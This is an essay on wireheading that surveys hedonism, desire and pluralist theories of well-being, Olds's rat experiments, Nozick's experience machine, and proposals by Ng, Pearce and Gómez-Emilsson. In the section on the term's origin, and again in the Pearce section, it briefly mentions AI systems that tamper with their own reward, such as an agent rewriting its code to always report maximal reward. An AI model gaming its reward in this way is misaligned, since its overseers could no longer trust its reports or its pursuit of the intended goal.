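# Wireheading or a world of many values: whether agents should want direct pleasure

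## What wireheading is and what the dispute is about

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the system that generates it, bypassing the events that normally cause it. The standard example is an electrode in the brain. Suppose a surgeon offers to implant one in a botanist, giving her intense pleasure that will not fade for the rest of her life. The device will not fail, and a nurse will keep her fed and clean. She will also lose interest in everything else, including her closest friend and the book on mosses she is halfway through writing, and she will not mind the loss. The dispute is about whether she, or any agent in her position, should want the operation.

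The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart considered a similar case in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He pictured "a bald-headed man with a number of electrodes protruding from his skull", one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. If everyone became an "electrode operator", Smart thought, people might neglect all other pursuits and the human race might die out. To set that worry aside, he supposed that the man works a full day at the office and then uses the electrodes for a few hours at home, with no ill effects. Smart was sure that this man would be contented and enjoying himself, but much less sure whether to call him happy.

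Wireheading does not require electrodes. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) defines it as the faking of reward signals, and includes drugs that mimic natural pleasure signals as well as brain stimulation. The boundary is not sharp, and Tomasik passes on a friend's suggestion that junk food, video games and sex with birth control are steps in the same direction, because they trigger rewards without the survival and reproduction that those rewards evolved to promote. Some writers also use the term more broadly than others. In HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism*, the philosopher David Pearce contrasts wireheading with "paradise engineering", the use of genetic engineering and nanotechnology to replace suffering with gradients of well-being. In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) uses "wirehead" for any being that has changed its reward architecture in order to be happy all the time, which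 would seem to include the people of Pearce's future.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of wireheading goes back to an experiment in which the psychologist James Olds placed a rat in an open arena with an electrode in its brain. He pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. He and his colleague Peter Milner reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

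In the experiments that followed, the rats controlled the current themselves. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a box with a pedal that delivered a shock of at most half a second. With the current off, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and about five times an hour after that. A rewarding current raised the rate to 200 or more an hour, and to as many as 7,000 at the most effective sites. One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and they accepted far more painful foot shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would accept to reach food. The effect depended on the electrode's position. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down when they had the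 pedal all day, and at some points the current drove the animals away.

Olds took these results as evidence against the leading theory of reward, which held that a reward only eases a drive such as hunger. He thought they supported the older hedonistic view that both the pursuit of pleasure and the avoidance of pain motivate behaviour. But all his figures measure behaviour, and later research distinguishes being driven towards something from enjoying it.

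The term "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction. His *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) opens with the discovery of a man's dried-out body in an armchair, with a cord running from "a current addict's transformer" on his head to the wall socket. Researchers in artificial intelligence later borrowed the word for systems that tamper with their own reward. Tomasik's examples are a light-seeking robot that ends up permanently pressed against a lightbulb and an agent that rewrites its own code to always report the highest possible reward. Neither machine needs to feel anything, which is why the definition includes reward as well as pleasure.

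### Three imagined machines

Much of the argument runs through imagined devices, and people often treat an objection to one of them as an objection to all.

A pure pleasure machine, such as the surgeon's electrode, gives pleasure without a simulated life. The electrode's user does not feel as if she is climbing a mountain or falling in love, and she needs no false beliefs, since she can know that her pleasure comes from an electric current.

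In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank. She picks two years' worth of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out briefly to choose the next batch. While inside the experience machine, she believes it is all really happening. In a 1989 retelling, Nozick made the stay lifelong. He thought the user would lose three things: actually doing what she seems to do, being a particular sort of person, such as a brave or kind one, and contact with any reality deeper than what people can construct.

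Whether the machine takes away that much is debatable. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics argues that someone in a virtual world really climbs the virtual Kilimanjaro, with the same planning, skill and risk, provided that the world is independent of her and she is not making it up. Nozick assumed that a person on his machine would not choose anything. They describe different devices, since Nozick's plays back a script and the virtual world responds to what its user does.

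The desire machine changes a person's desires to fit the world. In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) describes minor neurosurgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens. She then goes back to her ordinary life, sees it as it is, and approves of all of it. Nothing frustrates her any more, and for the same reason she has no motive to change anything, so she slides into lethargy.

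| | Pure pleasure machine | Experience machine | Desire machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it alters | the pleasure system | everything the user seems to live through | what the user wants |
| Pleasure | intense and constant | as much as the user selects | comes from approving of whatever happens |
| Apparent friendships, work, adventures | none | all that the user selects | whatever real life brings |
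| Real contact with people and events | gone in practice | gone | remains |
| True beliefs about one's own situation | can remain | gone | can remain |
| Earlier desires | lose their hold | remain, though mostly unmet | give way to new ones |
| Drive to change things | gone | active only inside the simulation | gone |

The objection that the user is deceived therefore applies to the experience machine but not to the electrode. Critics can object that life under the electrode is empty, but that objection doesn't apply to a device that simulates a whole career and family. The user of the desire machine is neither cut off from her friends nor wrong about them.

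### Three accounts of what is good for someone

How much these losses matter depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers generally recognise three families of theory about this. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) lists them as mental state theories, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonism, the best-known mental state theory, holds that only pleasure is good in itself for someone and only pain is bad in itself. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this view in *Utilitarianism*, excerpted in Gensler, Spurgin and Swindal's *Ethics* (2004). He held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, and that people have reason to seek anything else either for the pleasure in it or as a means to pleasure. Real events still matter, but only indirectly. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's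 *The Experience Machine*, a Nobel Prize improves the winner's life only through its effects on her mind, such as pleasure.

Desire theory is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, with strong desires counting for more than weak ones. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on the standard version, a desire is satisfied if the desired thing happens, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel any satisfaction.

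Pluralism is the view that several things are good in themselves, such as knowledge, friendship and pleasure, and that none of them reduces to another. Nozick expressed this view when he wrote that happiness can be precious and still be "one important thing among others". Pluralists usually add that the value of these goods does not depend on anyone wanting them. Nozick held that a connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it is important.

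Suppose the botanist accepts the surgeon's offer. A hedonist measures how good the botanist's life is for her by adding up her pleasure and subtracting her pain. On this view, the book and the friendship were good for her only because of the enjoyment they gave her, and the electrode gives her far more, so she is better off. Her friend's grief is bad for the friend and may be a moral reason against the operation, but it does not make the botanist's life worse for her.

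A desire theorist's verdict depends on what she wanted and when. If a colleague finishes the book on mosses, that satisfies a desire for the book to exist, even if she never hears of it, but not a desire to finish it herself. After the operation she wants the current instead, and she gets it, so the theorist has to decide whether to judge by her earlier desires or her present ones. The theorist must also choose how to assess a whole life. Heathwood distinguishes adding up all its satisfactions and frustrations from asking which life the person most wants to lead. These methods can give different answers, because someone may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction of her preferences.

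A pluralist counts the pleasure as a gain and the lost friendship and understanding as losses, and then has to weigh them. Pluralism alone doesn't guarantee that the losses outweigh the gain. Pluralists and desire theorists can agree about ordinary people, since nearly everybody wants friends and knowledge. They disagree about someone who has no interest in such things, such as the botanist, who has lost interest in them under the current. A desire theorist can say that friendship would not benefit such a person, whereas a pluralist who follows Nozick thinks that she is missing something.

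Some philosophers stand between hedonism and pluralism, and Smart used rough algebra to place them. Let *x* be the pleasantness of a state of mind, and let *y* and *z* be other qualities, such as how much understanding it involves. Jeremy Bentham, a plain hedonist, measures value by *x* alone. Mill, who believed in higher and lower pleasures, measures it by *x* × *y* × *z*, so a state with no pleasure has no value, but pleasure alone does not determine how much value a state has. G. E. Moore's formula is closer to (*x* + 1) × *y* × *z*, which means a joyless state can still have value. With an electrode, *x* is enormous while *y* and *z* are close to zero. The value is therefore enormous on Bentham's measure, but on the other two it depends on how close to zero *y* and *z* are.

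The theories also lead to different advice about the other machines. Forrester points out that a hedonist has to recommend both the experience machine and the desire machine, because both deliver pleasure. A desire theorist can reject the experience machine because it doesn't actually satisfy the user's desires, but seems bound to recommend the desire machine, which satisfies all of them. This reason for rejecting the experience machine applies only to people who want to live in touch with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard desire theory implies that the minority who would like to plug in would be better off doing so.

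### Good for, would choose, ought to want

Three questions about the surgeon's offer are easy to confuse: whether the electrode would be good for the botanist, whether she would choose it, and whether she ought to want it.

Her choice is a psychological fact, and it can go against her own good for many reasons. She might refuse the electrode for her friend's sake while believing it would be best for her, or she might refuse out of fear, as people put off going to the dentist. Nozick tried to remove such motives from his example by letting everyone else plug in too and by asking readers to ignore the brief distress of deciding. What she ought to want is separate from both her choice and her good, because it can depend on moral reasons and on standards for desires themselves. A hedonist about well-being can consistently say that the electrode is best for her and that she ought not to want it,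 since other people need her. Forrester limits "should" to the person's own well-being and assumes that what she should do always coincides with what makes her better off, but he grants that these are distinct questions that someone could answer differently.

Arguments on both sides infer what is good for people from what people want. Critics of hedonism often note that most people say they would refuse the experience machine, and conclude that reality is good for people in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not follow deductively, just as the fact that most people value wealth does not show that anyone who doesn't value it is mistaken. The argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation, in which the value of reality is supposed to explain why so many people care about it, but other explanations of the refusals then have to be considered.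 Mill argued in a similar way for hedonism. He claimed that the only proof that a thing is visible is that people see it, and that likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. But "desirable", in the sense he needed, means worth desiring, whereas "visible" means only that people can see a thing.

A person's choice can also change once she has the electrode. Smart observed that he would be annoyed to hear that he was to become an electrode addict tomorrow, even if he knew he would then be perfectly contented. He had been in the reverse position when he bought a ticket for a cable car. He knew he would soon wish he had not bought it, yet he would have been annoyed if the clerk had refused to sell it to him. So neither the botanist's reluctance beforehand nor her contentment afterwards settles by itself what is good for her or what she ought to want.

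### Four answers

The simplest answer to the surgeon is to take the pleasure, because only felt value, meaning how good an experience feels to the one having it, counts in the end. Pearce would build lasting bliss into a varied life. Minds would run on what the EA Forum's entry *David Pearce* quotes him as calling "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", so people would never suffer but would still respond to events and pursue many different things. Those who want to keep many values agree with Nozick that pleasure is one good among several, and that a life with nothing else lacks too much. Some, including Tomasik, hold that an agent should judge any change to its values by its current values, which gives it reason to refuse the wire whenever it cares about anything beyond its own reward.

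## The case for direct pleasure

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, from Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock argued that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. When Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them, Stock replied that they would be "so much better that the real thing won't be able to compete", and that taking them would be more fun than doing the scientific work. Yudkowsky granted that this might be true but still refused, because he wanted real discoveries as well as the joy.

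So Stock could be right about the fun without giving anyone a reason to take the pill. A full case for direct pleasure has to show that stimulation can feel at least as good as anything in ordinary life, and that only how a life feels makes it good for the person living it.

### Why stimulation could feel at least as good

A hedonist can defend the claim about feeling without any forecast about drugs. Let *h* be the felt value of a moment of experience. Let *A* be the set of brain states that ordinary living can produce, and *B* the set that direct stimulation can produce. The argument then runs:

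1. The felt value *h* of a moment depends only on the person's brain state at that moment.
2. Direct stimulation can produce every brain state that ordinary living can produce, so *A* ⊆ *B*.
3. Therefore the maximum of *h* over *B* is at least as high as the maximum of *h* over *A*.

Suppose the best moment of the botanist's life comes when she identifies a new species of moss. Some pattern of activity in her brain underlies what she feels. If a device can produce the same pattern, she will feel the same, so the best experience the device can offer is at least as good as that moment. Likewise, if a restaurant adds dishes to its menu and drops none, its best dish is at least as good as before.

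The philosopher Wendy Donner would reject the idea that only the brain state matters. According to *In Defense of Happiness*, she distinguishes experiences by their causes as well as by how they feel, so she would count the pleasure of a real friendship as a different and better experience than a perfect copy of it. Silverstein replies that a hedonist can restate the theory so that it refers only to how experiences feel. That version is enough for the argument here, because *h* measures only that feeling.

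The argument also treats felt value as a single quantity. A good meal, a brisk walk and a piece of music feel so different that many philosophers doubt they have any feeling in common. Shelly Kagan suggested that pleasantness is like volume, which allows people to rank sounds that are otherwise nothing alike. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, objected that people can pick out volume when they attend to sounds but find no such common property in their pleasures. In support of a single scale, Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, cites research by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated bodily and mental pleasures on one scale and then tended to choose whatever gave the highest total. Even if some experiences are not comparable, part of the argument still holds. For any state in *A*, *B* contains one that is at least as good, because it contains that same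 state.

The premise that *B* includes all of *A* is much harder to defend for real devices. An electrode in the pleasure system doesn't give anyone the experience of recognising a moss. The premise holds for Nozick's experience machine only because he stipulated that it could give any experience, and it fails for a machine that gives only pleasure. Stock's pill is somewhere between the two. If the joy of discovery depends partly on believing that one has discovered something, the pill has to supply that belief too. Nozick's 1989 version of the machine deals with this by making users forget that they plugged in, so that knowing it doesn't spoil their pleasures. The pill may also have to supply curiosity. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Silverstein quotes, thought that people get the most pleasure from study only if they have "an ardour of curiosity" that takes their minds off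 themselves.

An easy way to save the premise is to count "off" as one of the device's settings, so that every ordinary state is available to the device's owner. But this shows only that she loses nothing by having the choice, not that she should ever switch the device on. Even the weaker claim assumes that having the device within reach doesn't spoil her enjoyment of everything else.

The argument also has difficulty with whole lives, because it compares only moments. Silverstein takes a person's well-being over a period to be the integral of her well-being at each moment. On this measure, an intense pleasure can contribute less than a mild one if it is short or leaves her unable to enjoy much afterwards. Ten hours at a felt value of 5 come to 50, whereas one hour at 20 followed by nine hours at 1 comes to 29. To apply the argument to lives, a hedonist has to let *A* and *B* stand for whole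 sequences of experience. The reasoning then works only if the device can reproduce an entire life's worth of experience, rather than just the peaks.

The argument leaves open which state in *B* is best, and it may not be one of bare pleasure. Crisp imagined a soul in heaven who must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. The oyster feels only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its life can be as long as the soul likes. If only intensity and duration count, a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's. To avoid this conclusion, Crisp considered a reader who has enjoyed both *Pride and Prejudice* and a glass of ice-cold lemonade. She may say that no amount of lemonade would make up for losing her enjoyment of the novel's wit and characterization. A hedonist can accept her ranking because she is still ranking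 enjoyments.

If Crisp is right, the best state in *B* contains novels, music and friends, or convincing copies of them, and someone who cares only about how life feels should prefer the experience machine to the electrode. But the angel who offers the soul its choice of lives might also change its desires, so that it enjoys being an oyster far more than it would have enjoyed being Haydn. Crisp accepts that the oyster's life would then be better for it. So bare pleasure is the worse option only as long as people's capacities for enjoyment stay roughly as they are.

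### Ng's proposal

The argument so far supports only "at least as good", but Stock said "better". For "better" to be true, *B* must contain something outside *A* that feels better than everything in *A*. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1997) thought it does. He wrote that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres would lead to "quantum leaps" in happiness, and that this line of research was largely disregarded. He still held this view in his 80,000 Hours interview, *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world*.

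Ng argues from evolution. The pleasure of eating fades as an animal fills up, which protects it from eating too much. People also get used to their successes, and even a Nobel Prize is said to give its winner a high for only about two weeks. But nothing in evolutionary history stimulated the pleasure centres except through the senses, so animals had no need to evolve a limit in the centres themselves. Ng concludes that direct stimulation could give intense pleasure for years without weakening. He mentions a monkey that pressed a button three times a second for sixteen hours a day, and says he would gladly be the first human to take its place.

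If this is right, it supplies what the formal argument lacked, a pleasure that exceeds the natural ceiling and lasts. The evolutionary reasoning is suggestive but not conclusive. It suggests why selection would not have produced a limit on direct stimulation, but nerve cells might still adapt to constant stimulation for some unrelated reason. The monkey's persistence, like that of Olds's rats, shows only how hard it would work for the current.

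Ng is more cautious about human patients. He reports that people chose to use the stimulation for no more than half an hour a day, and he doubts that it is as fulfilling as a full sexual relationship. He welcomes this moderate use because it makes addiction less of a worry. But it is also awkward for him, since we might expect people who had found the best feeling of their lives to want more of it. His claim is better read as a prediction about future devices than as a description of existing ones.

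Ng wants governments to pay for research on a safe brain-stimulation device that would cost no more than a television. He does not suggest that people should give up everything else for it, and he expects its users to still need company. If some of them began to neglect their duties to others, especially to future generations, he would restrict the electricity to certain hours.

### Three meanings of "more absorbing"

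When people call a pleasure more absorbing than ordinary life, they may mean that it feels better, that it holds their attention, or that it makes them want more.

An experience can hold someone's attention without feeling good, as a toothache does, and it may also feel bad without holding their attention. In an example of Daniel Haybron's, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, someone gets so used to a refrigerator's whine that he no longer notices it, and when it stops he is struck by the glorious silence. Haybron thinks the noise was unpleasant all along. The philosopher Fred Feldman disagrees because he thinks nobody can have an experience without being aware of it at the time. If Haybron is right, how good a moment feels can depend on things the person isn't attending to.

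Wanting more of something is also different from taking pleasure in it. Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes them so addictive that almost everyone craves them constantly. Smoking gives no pleasure, and people neglect the rest of their lives and are unhappy as a result. Yet they refuse a cure when offered one, because all they want is another cigarette. Other pleasures leave no wish for more. The philosopher Justin Gosling described a person who enjoys a faint whiff of scent but would feel sick if it lingered.

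Whether Stock's remark about competition is true depends on which of these he meant. A pill could drive out science because scientists could not stop taking it, even if each dose felt worse than an ordinary afternoon in the laboratory. A hedonist would then have no reason to recommend it. Only the claim that the pill feels better bears directly on *h*. How strongly it holds attention and how much craving it causes matter to a hedonist only for their effects, or as rough evidence of how the pill feels. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the brain has partly separate processes for wanting and liking.

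On Crisp's hedonist account, an experience is a pleasure because the person having it desires it at that moment, in response to how it feels. A craving for the next cigarette meets neither condition, so the account is compatible with the distinction between craving and pleasure.

### From what feels best to what is worth wanting

Even if the pill does feel best, that is a reason to take it only if hedonism is true. Jeremy Bentham opened his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by calling pain and pleasure "two sovereign masters" that determine both what people do and what they ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out an argument that links the two claims. If people are ultimately moved only by pleasure and pain, and only the things that ultimately move people have value, then only pleasure is good and only pain is bad.

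Both premises are open to doubt. Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill seems to be a counterexample to the premise about motives, because he expects more pleasure from taking it. A follower of Bentham could reply that Yudkowsky refuses because the thought of the pill is unpleasant to him now. But if any wish can count as a disguised wish for pleasure, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

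Most recent arguments don't rely on Bentham's psychology. In *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, Buscicchi (2021) describes a partial revival of hedonism as philosophers have lost confidence that the experience machine refutes it. Ben Bradley, one of its defenders, argued in *Well-Being and Death* (2009) that pleasure is what makes life go well, and later wrote the chapter on hedonism in *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics* (2026).

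In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) bases the theory on what he calls the experience requirement, roughly the idea that something can benefit or harm a person only by affecting her experience. D. W. Haslett, whom Silverstein quotes, makes the same point by asking critics why something that could never make any difference to a person's experiences would make her worse off. The requirement is attractive, and anyone who accepts it has to deny that an undetectable loss of contact with reality harms a person. But it doesn't entail hedonism. Someone could agree that only experience counts, yet think that a varied and thoughtful experience is better than an equally pleasant monotonous one, and so might accept the experience machine but turn down the electrode.

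Crisp compares two lives. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is kind and brave, and enjoys all of it. Q has been on an experience machine since birth and has exactly the same experiences as P. Hedonism implies that their lives are equally good for them, and Crisp admits that most people will recoil from this. He tries to weaken that reaction by asking where it comes from. Early hunter-gatherers probably rewarded achievement with food and status, so people may have learned to prize it for reasons that have little to do with its real worth. Crisp allows that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but he thinks its value depends less on what other people admire, since all human beings have sought it.

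He then describes R, who does everything that P does but takes no pleasure in any of it. Crisp doubts that such a life would be of any value to R. Many readers will agree, but R's case suggests only that a good life needs some pleasure. It may need other things too. Mill's measure, in Smart's algebra, also gives R's life a score of zero, even though it counts more than pleasure. Crisp claims only that hedonism is a reasonable view, not that he has shown it to be true.

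Rawlette makes the much stronger claim that what it *means* for an experience to be intrinsically good (good because of its own internal properties) is that it feels good. She imagines a scientist who lists all the qualities of conscious experience and finds one that she can only describe as "good" or "positive". On this view, the cause of a pleasure doesn't affect its intrinsic value. If a torturer's pleasure feels as good as the pleasure of nursing an injured bird back to health, the two are equally good in themselves, although a disposition to enjoy torture is terrible for everyone else. By the same reasoning, joy from a pill would be as good in itself as joy from a discovery.

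Rawlette supports the claim about meaning by pointing out that it sounds incoherent to call pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way. But this only tests whether pleasure must be good, not whether anything else can be. The claim "Understanding the world is good in itself, even when it isn't enjoyable" may be false, but it isn't a contradiction, and Nozick wasn't misusing English when he made similar claims.

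In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu compares the reliability of different ways of forming moral beliefs, which he measures by the share of the resulting beliefs that are true. He argues that introspection is reliable about what experiences are like, and that people can recognize through it that pleasure is good, just as they can recognize that sounds have volume. He considers the other sources of moral belief unreliable. Societies have disagreed even about whether genocide is permissible, so many of them must have been badly wrong, and evolution shaped moral feelings to help people survive and reproduce rather than to make them right about morality. Since the only reliable source supports only pleasure, Sinhababu concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

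Introspection may not be able to do this much. If goodness is something more than the feeling of pleasure, attending closely to the feeling may not reveal it. Introspection does reveal goodness if goodness is the feeling itself, but the hedonist was supposed to establish that the two are identical. The final step also needs further argument. A lack of reliable evidence for other goods is a reason to suspend judgement about them, but it doesn't by itself show that they probably don't exist.

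Crisp has since offered a simpler argument from agreement: few serious thinkers have denied that innocent pleasure is good, whereas philosophers have always argued about the value of things like deep personal relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that he is counting mainly Western philosophers, nearly all of them men, in societies that left the care of relationships to women. At most, the agreement shows that pleasure has the best claim to being a good, but the case for direct pleasure requires it to be the only good.

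### Did pleasure make people want everything else?

If only pleasure is good for people, it is puzzling that they want so many other things for their own sake. Silverstein's explanation, which draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, is that a desire grows stronger when acting on it makes someone happy and fades when acting on it makes her unhappy. A student might take up philosophy because she enjoys it and, after years of enjoyment, want to do it for its own sake. She would then carry on for a while even if it stopped making her happy.

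Silverstein combines this with Sidgwick's paradox of hedonism, which holds that people who care too much about their own pleasure tend to get less of it. Experience therefore weakens the desire to pursue only pleasure and strengthens the desires for friendship and independence. People become attached to reality in the same way, learning to want the truth because deception usually ends in suffering.

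Silverstein concludes that refusing the experience machine is poor evidence against hedonism, because the desire to stay in touch with reality developed in a world where losing touch with it hurts, and on the machine it doesn't. He also makes the bolder claim that the way this desire developed supports hedonism. In his view, all desires point towards happiness, which would be a mysterious coincidence unless happiness were the only thing good in itself for people.

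The bolder claim fails because the origin of a desire does not determine what it is a desire for. A child might start practising the piano because her parents reward her with sweets, and ten years later want to play Schubert well. The sweets explain how she came to want this, but they are not what she wants now, and nobody would infer that they are the only good thing about playing. Silverstein accepts that desires outgrow their origins, as the philosophy student's did. It is also no coincidence that people's desires tend to lead to happiness. If happiness strengthens whichever desires lead to it, this will happen whether or not anything else is good.

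His point about the refusals is harder to dismiss. A dislike of deception that people learned from its painful consequences may well be a bad guide to a machine where deception has no such consequences. Some people may also refuse because they prefer the life they already have. But discounting the refusals only removes an objection to hedonism and doesn't give anyone a positive reason to plug in.

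Silverstein also thinks it is good that people want to stay in touch with reality, though he believes they would be better off on the machine, because the machine is imaginary and in the actual world this desire makes them happier. If someone built a reliable machine, that reason for keeping the desire would no longer apply to anyone who could use it.

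## The case for lasting bliss within a varied life

Someone can accept that only felt value counts and still reject the surgeon's electrode, because the botanist might be able to feel just as good while continuing to study mosses. David Pearce has argued for something like this since the 1990s.

### Moving the scale

In his 1999 essay *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, Pearce complains that people reduce any plan to abolish suffering to one of two nightmares. One is soma, the drug that keeps the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* content and docile. The other is Olds's rat, pressing its lever until it dies of self-neglect. Pearce wants neither. On his account, everyone's mood fluctuates around a set-point that depends heavily on genes, and feedback in the brain pulls mood back to it after good and bad events alike. Natural selection kept the set-point low because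 discontent helped animals reproduce. Pearce would rewrite the genome to make it much higher, and he regards drugs and electrodes as "dirty and inelegant stopgaps" until then.

Moods would still go up and down. Pearce thinks emotions such as fear and disgust spread because they carried useful information, and that different degrees of well-being could carry it instead. In posts on his website, Pearce (2026) compares the result to lovemaking, which has "peaks and dips" but is pleasant throughout.

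Suppose the botanist's moods range from −10 to 10, where 0 feels neither good nor bad. If genetic engineers raised every mood by 15, her moods would range from 5 to 25.

| | Original scale | Scale raised by 15 | Constant bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a new moss | 9 | 24 | 25 |
| Dinner with her friend | 6 | 21 | 25 |
| Labelling specimens | −1 | 14 | 25 |
| Burning her hand | −8 | 7 | 25 |

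On the raised scale, she ranks the four in the same order, with the same gaps between them. Dinner beats labelling by 7 points in both columns. Constant bliss gives her more pleasure at every moment, but it removes the ranking, so her feelings no longer give her any reason to take her hand off the stove.

The raised scale does change choices that affect how long she is awake. If dreamless sleep stays at 0, one hour at 9 followed by an hour's sleep totals 9 on the original scale, which beats two hours at 4. On the raised scale, the first option totals 24 and the second 38, so the second is now better. Pearce would probably welcome this, since it means being awake has become more worthwhile.

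It is less clear that a feeling of 7 would make anyone pull her hand away. That depends on whether people respond to the difference between feelings or to something special about pain. The comparison with lovemaking suggests that differences can be enough, but lovemaking doesn't normally require an instant recoil. Pearce also hopes to learn from people whose mood is naturally very high, such as Jo Cameron, who feels neither pain nor anxiety and assumed that her usual mood was normal. But someone who feels no pain lacks the signal, so her case doesn't show that a pleasant substitute would work. Pearce goes well beyond any such case when he suggests that the future's worst moments could feel better than today's best, which would put the bottom of the botanist's scale above 10.

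### From 1999 to 2026

The later version of the essay, *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (2026), carries Pearce's name, but a chat log on HedWeb (2026) shows that the AI model Claude wrote it from a one-sentence request. This makes it a weaker guide to the details of his thinking than his own posts. Both versions are works of advocacy, and their claims about brain chemistry show what the plan assumes rather than how the brain works.

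Both versions have the same goal, but they use the rat differently. In 1999 Pearce described the animal as enraptured, and he used wireheading to answer the worry that people would get bored with lifelong bliss. He wrote that people tire of food and sex, but that stimulation of the pleasure centres "never palls". In the revision, the rat intensely wants the stimulation without much liking it, and is "urgently miserable" rather than blissful. This makes it easier to reject the rat as a picture of paradise, but it also removes Pearce's evidence that pleasure doesn't fade.

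The proposed target in the brain has also changed. In 1999 Pearce pointed out that drugs acting on dopamine tend to make animals more exploratory and widen the range of things they find rewarding, and he expected a happier future to be more diverse for that reason. The 2026 plan is to act on the brain's systems for liking and leave wanting intact. It has to avoid producing a creature that feels good all the time but has no motivation to do anything. A third worry comes from the example of an AI system that hacks its own reward. The reply is that no outside designer gave people a goal for which their pleasure is only a proxy.

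The revision focuses less on ecstasy than on raising the floor of experience, which it compares to curing malaria. A higher floor is easier to defend than bliss, since hardly anyone objects to curing depression. But the botanist was not ill, so the comparison with medicine does not explain why she should want her dinners to go from 6 to 21. For that, Pearce needs the claim that more felt value is always better.

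### Cycling between kinds of euphoria

Pearce's gradients vary how good life feels, whereas Gómez-Emilsson is more concerned with varying the kind of good feeling. He distinguishes fast euphoria, which people get from stimulants, exercise or looking forward to something, from slow euphoria, which they get from opioids, massage or a hug. He adds a spiritual euphoria, which comes from philosophy, prayer or psychedelics and concerns how a person sees "the big picture".

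He thinks that two feedback mechanisms limit drug users who chase fast or slow euphoria. Each dose has less effect than the one before, and stopping brings on the opposite state, so that too much calm ends in anxiety and too much exhilaration in a low-level depression. He thinks electrodes seem to avoid both mechanisms, but their users may then neglect everything else. Fast euphoria is especially risky because it makes whatever a person is doing more compelling, which is how people on methamphetamine end up gambling or playing games for tens of hours. It also makes people think less far ahead, so someone who normally saves for her retirement in 2059 may, on the drug, care only about the next few hours.

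Gómez-Emilsson would redirect the feedback instead of removing it. Enjoying one kind of euphoria would temporarily dull a person's response to that kind and make another kind easier to reach. Fast euphoria would lead to spiritual, spiritual to slow, and slow back to fast. His two imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, go through this cycle once a day. They work with great zest in the morning, spend the afternoon in strange and creative states, and relax completely at night. Each state gradually becomes less appealing, so they don't get stuck in it, and they don't dread the change because the next state is pleasant too.

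Only a small part of this rests on data. For his master's thesis, Gómez-Emilsson studied mood updates from hundreds of thousands of users of the social network Experience Project, who chose from 176 mood words. He calculated how likely each mood was to follow each other mood, and found clusters of moods within which people tended to stay. "Hopeful" and "relieved" were stepping stones from depressed moods to positive ones, while "blessed" and "loved" predicted long stays among the positive ones. Because he only observed these patterns, his data can't show that anyone could engineer three euphorias to follow one another in a ring. The genetic rewiring is speculation, and he expects it to take billions of dollars of research.

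His account of how such people would survive is even more speculative. He fears "pure replicators", minds that don't care how they or anyone else feels and put everything into surviving and multiplying. Happy minds would have to compete with them, and he suggests that they could earn a living by exploring new states of consciousness and selling what they learn. That would require many customers who want to feel better, which would exclude pure replicators.

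### Bramble on repeated pleasures

In both of these schemes, variety is useful because it carries information or keeps people from getting stuck. Bramble, who bases his hedonism on the experience requirement, thinks variety also makes a life better in itself. He uses this idea to respond to Fred Feldman's example of Porky, who spends many happy years having sex with pigs and has no human friends, no other pleasures and no interesting knowledge. Porky's life doesn't seem to be going very well for him, however long it lasts. Bramble argues that a hedonist can agree, for two reasons. The pleasures of love and learning may be greater than they appear, since they build up slowly and people enjoy them most when attending to something else. Also, pleasures that feel no different from earlier ones add nothing in themselves to the value of a life.

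An ordinary hedonist adds pleasures up, so ten identical cups of coffee worth 4 each come to 40. Bramble instead considers which kinds of pleasure a life contained and how strong each was at its peak. By that method, ten identical cups count for no more than one. Likewise, once the botanist has felt the pleasure the electrode produces, another forty years of it add nothing.

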